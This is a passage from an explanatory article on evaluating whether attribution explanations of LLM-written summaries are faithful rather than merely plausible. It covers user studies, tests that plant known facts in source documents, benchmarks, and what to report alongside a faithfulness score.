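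Such annotations help check whether an explanation points to text that people consider relevant. They can't show what a model did, because they depend only on the meeting and the summary. Suppose two models write the same sentence about a postponed deadline, one from the chair's announcement and the other from a colleague's later recap. The annotations would be the same for both. If they included both passages, a faithful explanation of the second model that named only the recap would score lower for leaving out the announcement. Agreement with the annotations therefore measures plausibility. For this reason, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh chose datasets without human explanations.

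Replacing people with LLMs doesn't solve the problem. The paper on energy-based surrogates compares attributions for GPT-4o mini's answers with importance scores from several LLMs, and rightly calls the result plausibility. The LLMs disagreed with each other, so an explanation could score well against one and poorly against another. The sentence that Gemma-2-9B ranked first was among Llama-3.1-8B's top choices 83% of the time, but among GPT-4o mini's only 49% of the time.

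A study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how far people's perception of explanations can diverge from an automatic test. The researchers showed machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company XSum articles with DistilBART's summaries and coloured highlights, and analysed answers from 88 participants. Asked which of two explanations better described how the model had generated the summary, participants favoured the one built with BERTScore in 57% of answers and the one built with log probability in 35%. In the rest, they said the two were identical.

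The participants couldn't see how DistilBART had produced the summaries, so they had to judge the explanations by what looked reasonable. The researchers infer that in some cases nothing may be lost by having only a model's text. That doesn't follow from the preferences of people who couldn't check the explanations, although the researchers acknowledge that the study measures perception, not fidelity.

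The participants' judgements of the algorithms differed from the results of the automatic test on the same model and dataset. In the test, C-LIME and L-SHAP had tied with an area of 14.7 each, while PartitionSHAP had scored only 10.7. The participants, however, judged C-LIME significantly more faithful than L-SHAP, and the difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP was not significant. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the user study broadly agrees with the automatic evaluation.

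### Planting a known source

When the correct explanation is unknown, evaluators can create cases where they know the cause. For example, they could add a sentence to the Whitby item saying that a fictitious councillor, Odette Marrow, had proposed the closure. The model can't have learned the name in training. If the name appears in summaries of the altered item and never in summaries of the original, the added sentence must be its source, and a good attribution method should rank that sentence first for the name.

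Variations on this test can address the other difficulties. Repeating the name in a distant sentence creates known redundancy, and a good method should identify both sentences. To create a known combination, one added sentence could say that the councillor for Ruswarp had proposed the closure, and another that Odette Marrow represents Ruswarp. A summary that names Marrow as the proposer then needs both sentences.

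Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a planted test of this kind when they inserted strings to make a model refuse to summarise, but a refusal is much simpler than a summary. White-box tests, which use a summariser with a known mechanism, are another check.

Amara and colleagues propose a broader benchmark made of paired inputs that differ in one "decisive" word. In one example, the prompt calls a grandmother either "loving" or "strict" before "however she also tends to be", and this word should strongly affect what comes next. They want linguists to choose the words, although they suggest a neural network might automate the task. A linguist can identify the word that ought to matter, but unless the evaluator confirms that changing it alters the model's output, the benchmark again measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

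Even then, the evaluator knows only that "loving" should score highly, not what the other words should score. Amara and colleagues therefore suggest assessing the decisive words separately from the rest. They also point out that researchers can measure success in several ways, such as by the rank of the decisive word or by whether its score exceeds a threshold, and should justify their choice.

In 2024, one group of researchers knew of no comprehensive benchmark for explanations of generated text. Some later tests create a known conflict or cause. Abbas and colleagues used edited dates to do this in 2026, but their tests concern answers to questions rather than summaries.

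Tests that use planted facts also have limits. An invented name is conspicuous, and the model usually has to copy it, so a method that traces "Odette Marrow" may still fail on wording the model did not copy, such as "flood-damaged". The test can use only documents whose planted fact appears in the summary, and these may be the documents where the fact is easiest to trace. It also identifies a cause of the generated text without showing the steps by which the model got from one to the other.

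### What to report with a faithfulness result

Readers can learn little from a faithfulness score unless they know the choices made in measuring it. The table lists what they need to know, using the claim about "flood-damaged" as an example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The words or fact to explain, and whether the test scores the original tokens or new summaries | The phrase "flood-damaged", tested both ways |
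| Scorer | The scorer that built the explanation, and at least one different scorer that judged it | Log probability to build it, and the share of summaries that mention a flood to judge it |
| Perturbation | What changed, what replaced it, and how natural the result is | Delete sentence 2, then replace the flood with a lorry |
| Baselines | How simple alternatives perform with the same amount of text | A random sentence, the opening sentence, and the sentence most similar to the summary |
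| Repeated samples | The number of summaries for each version, including the unchanged document | 20 summaries of each version |
| Uncertainty | The range of likely results for other documents | A 95% interval over all the articles tested |

The baselines should be hard to beat. Xu and Durrett included random selection and the opening of the article, which is a sensible guess for news. Text similarity should also be a baseline because string matching did so well on biographies. A method that can't outperform it may be detecting shared wording rather than influence. Planting a few facts would provide a further check, since their source is known.

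Testing a single claim need not take many summaries. The original Whitby item and its two altered versions would take 60 in all. Testing 100 articles with one claim each would take 6,000, not counting baselines. An evaluator who cannot generate that many could use log probabilities for every article and regenerate summaries for only some of them.

Variation between repeated runs is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the result. The paper on energy-based surrogates reports standard deviations over three random seeds. For Gemma's own importance scores under entailment, the standard deviation is 0.001, so running the same prompts again gives almost the same average. Someone choosing between methods needs to know how much the result would change with different biographies, which this standard deviation doesn't measure.

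To estimate that, an evaluator can calculate the difference between two methods separately for each article. Suppose that over 100 articles, removing the text one method chose lowers the log probability by an average of 0.3 more than removing the text the other chose, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√100, or 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The first method may be better, but 100 articles aren't enough to tell. With the same average and standard deviation, 400 articles would narrow the interval to between about 0.1 and 0.5.
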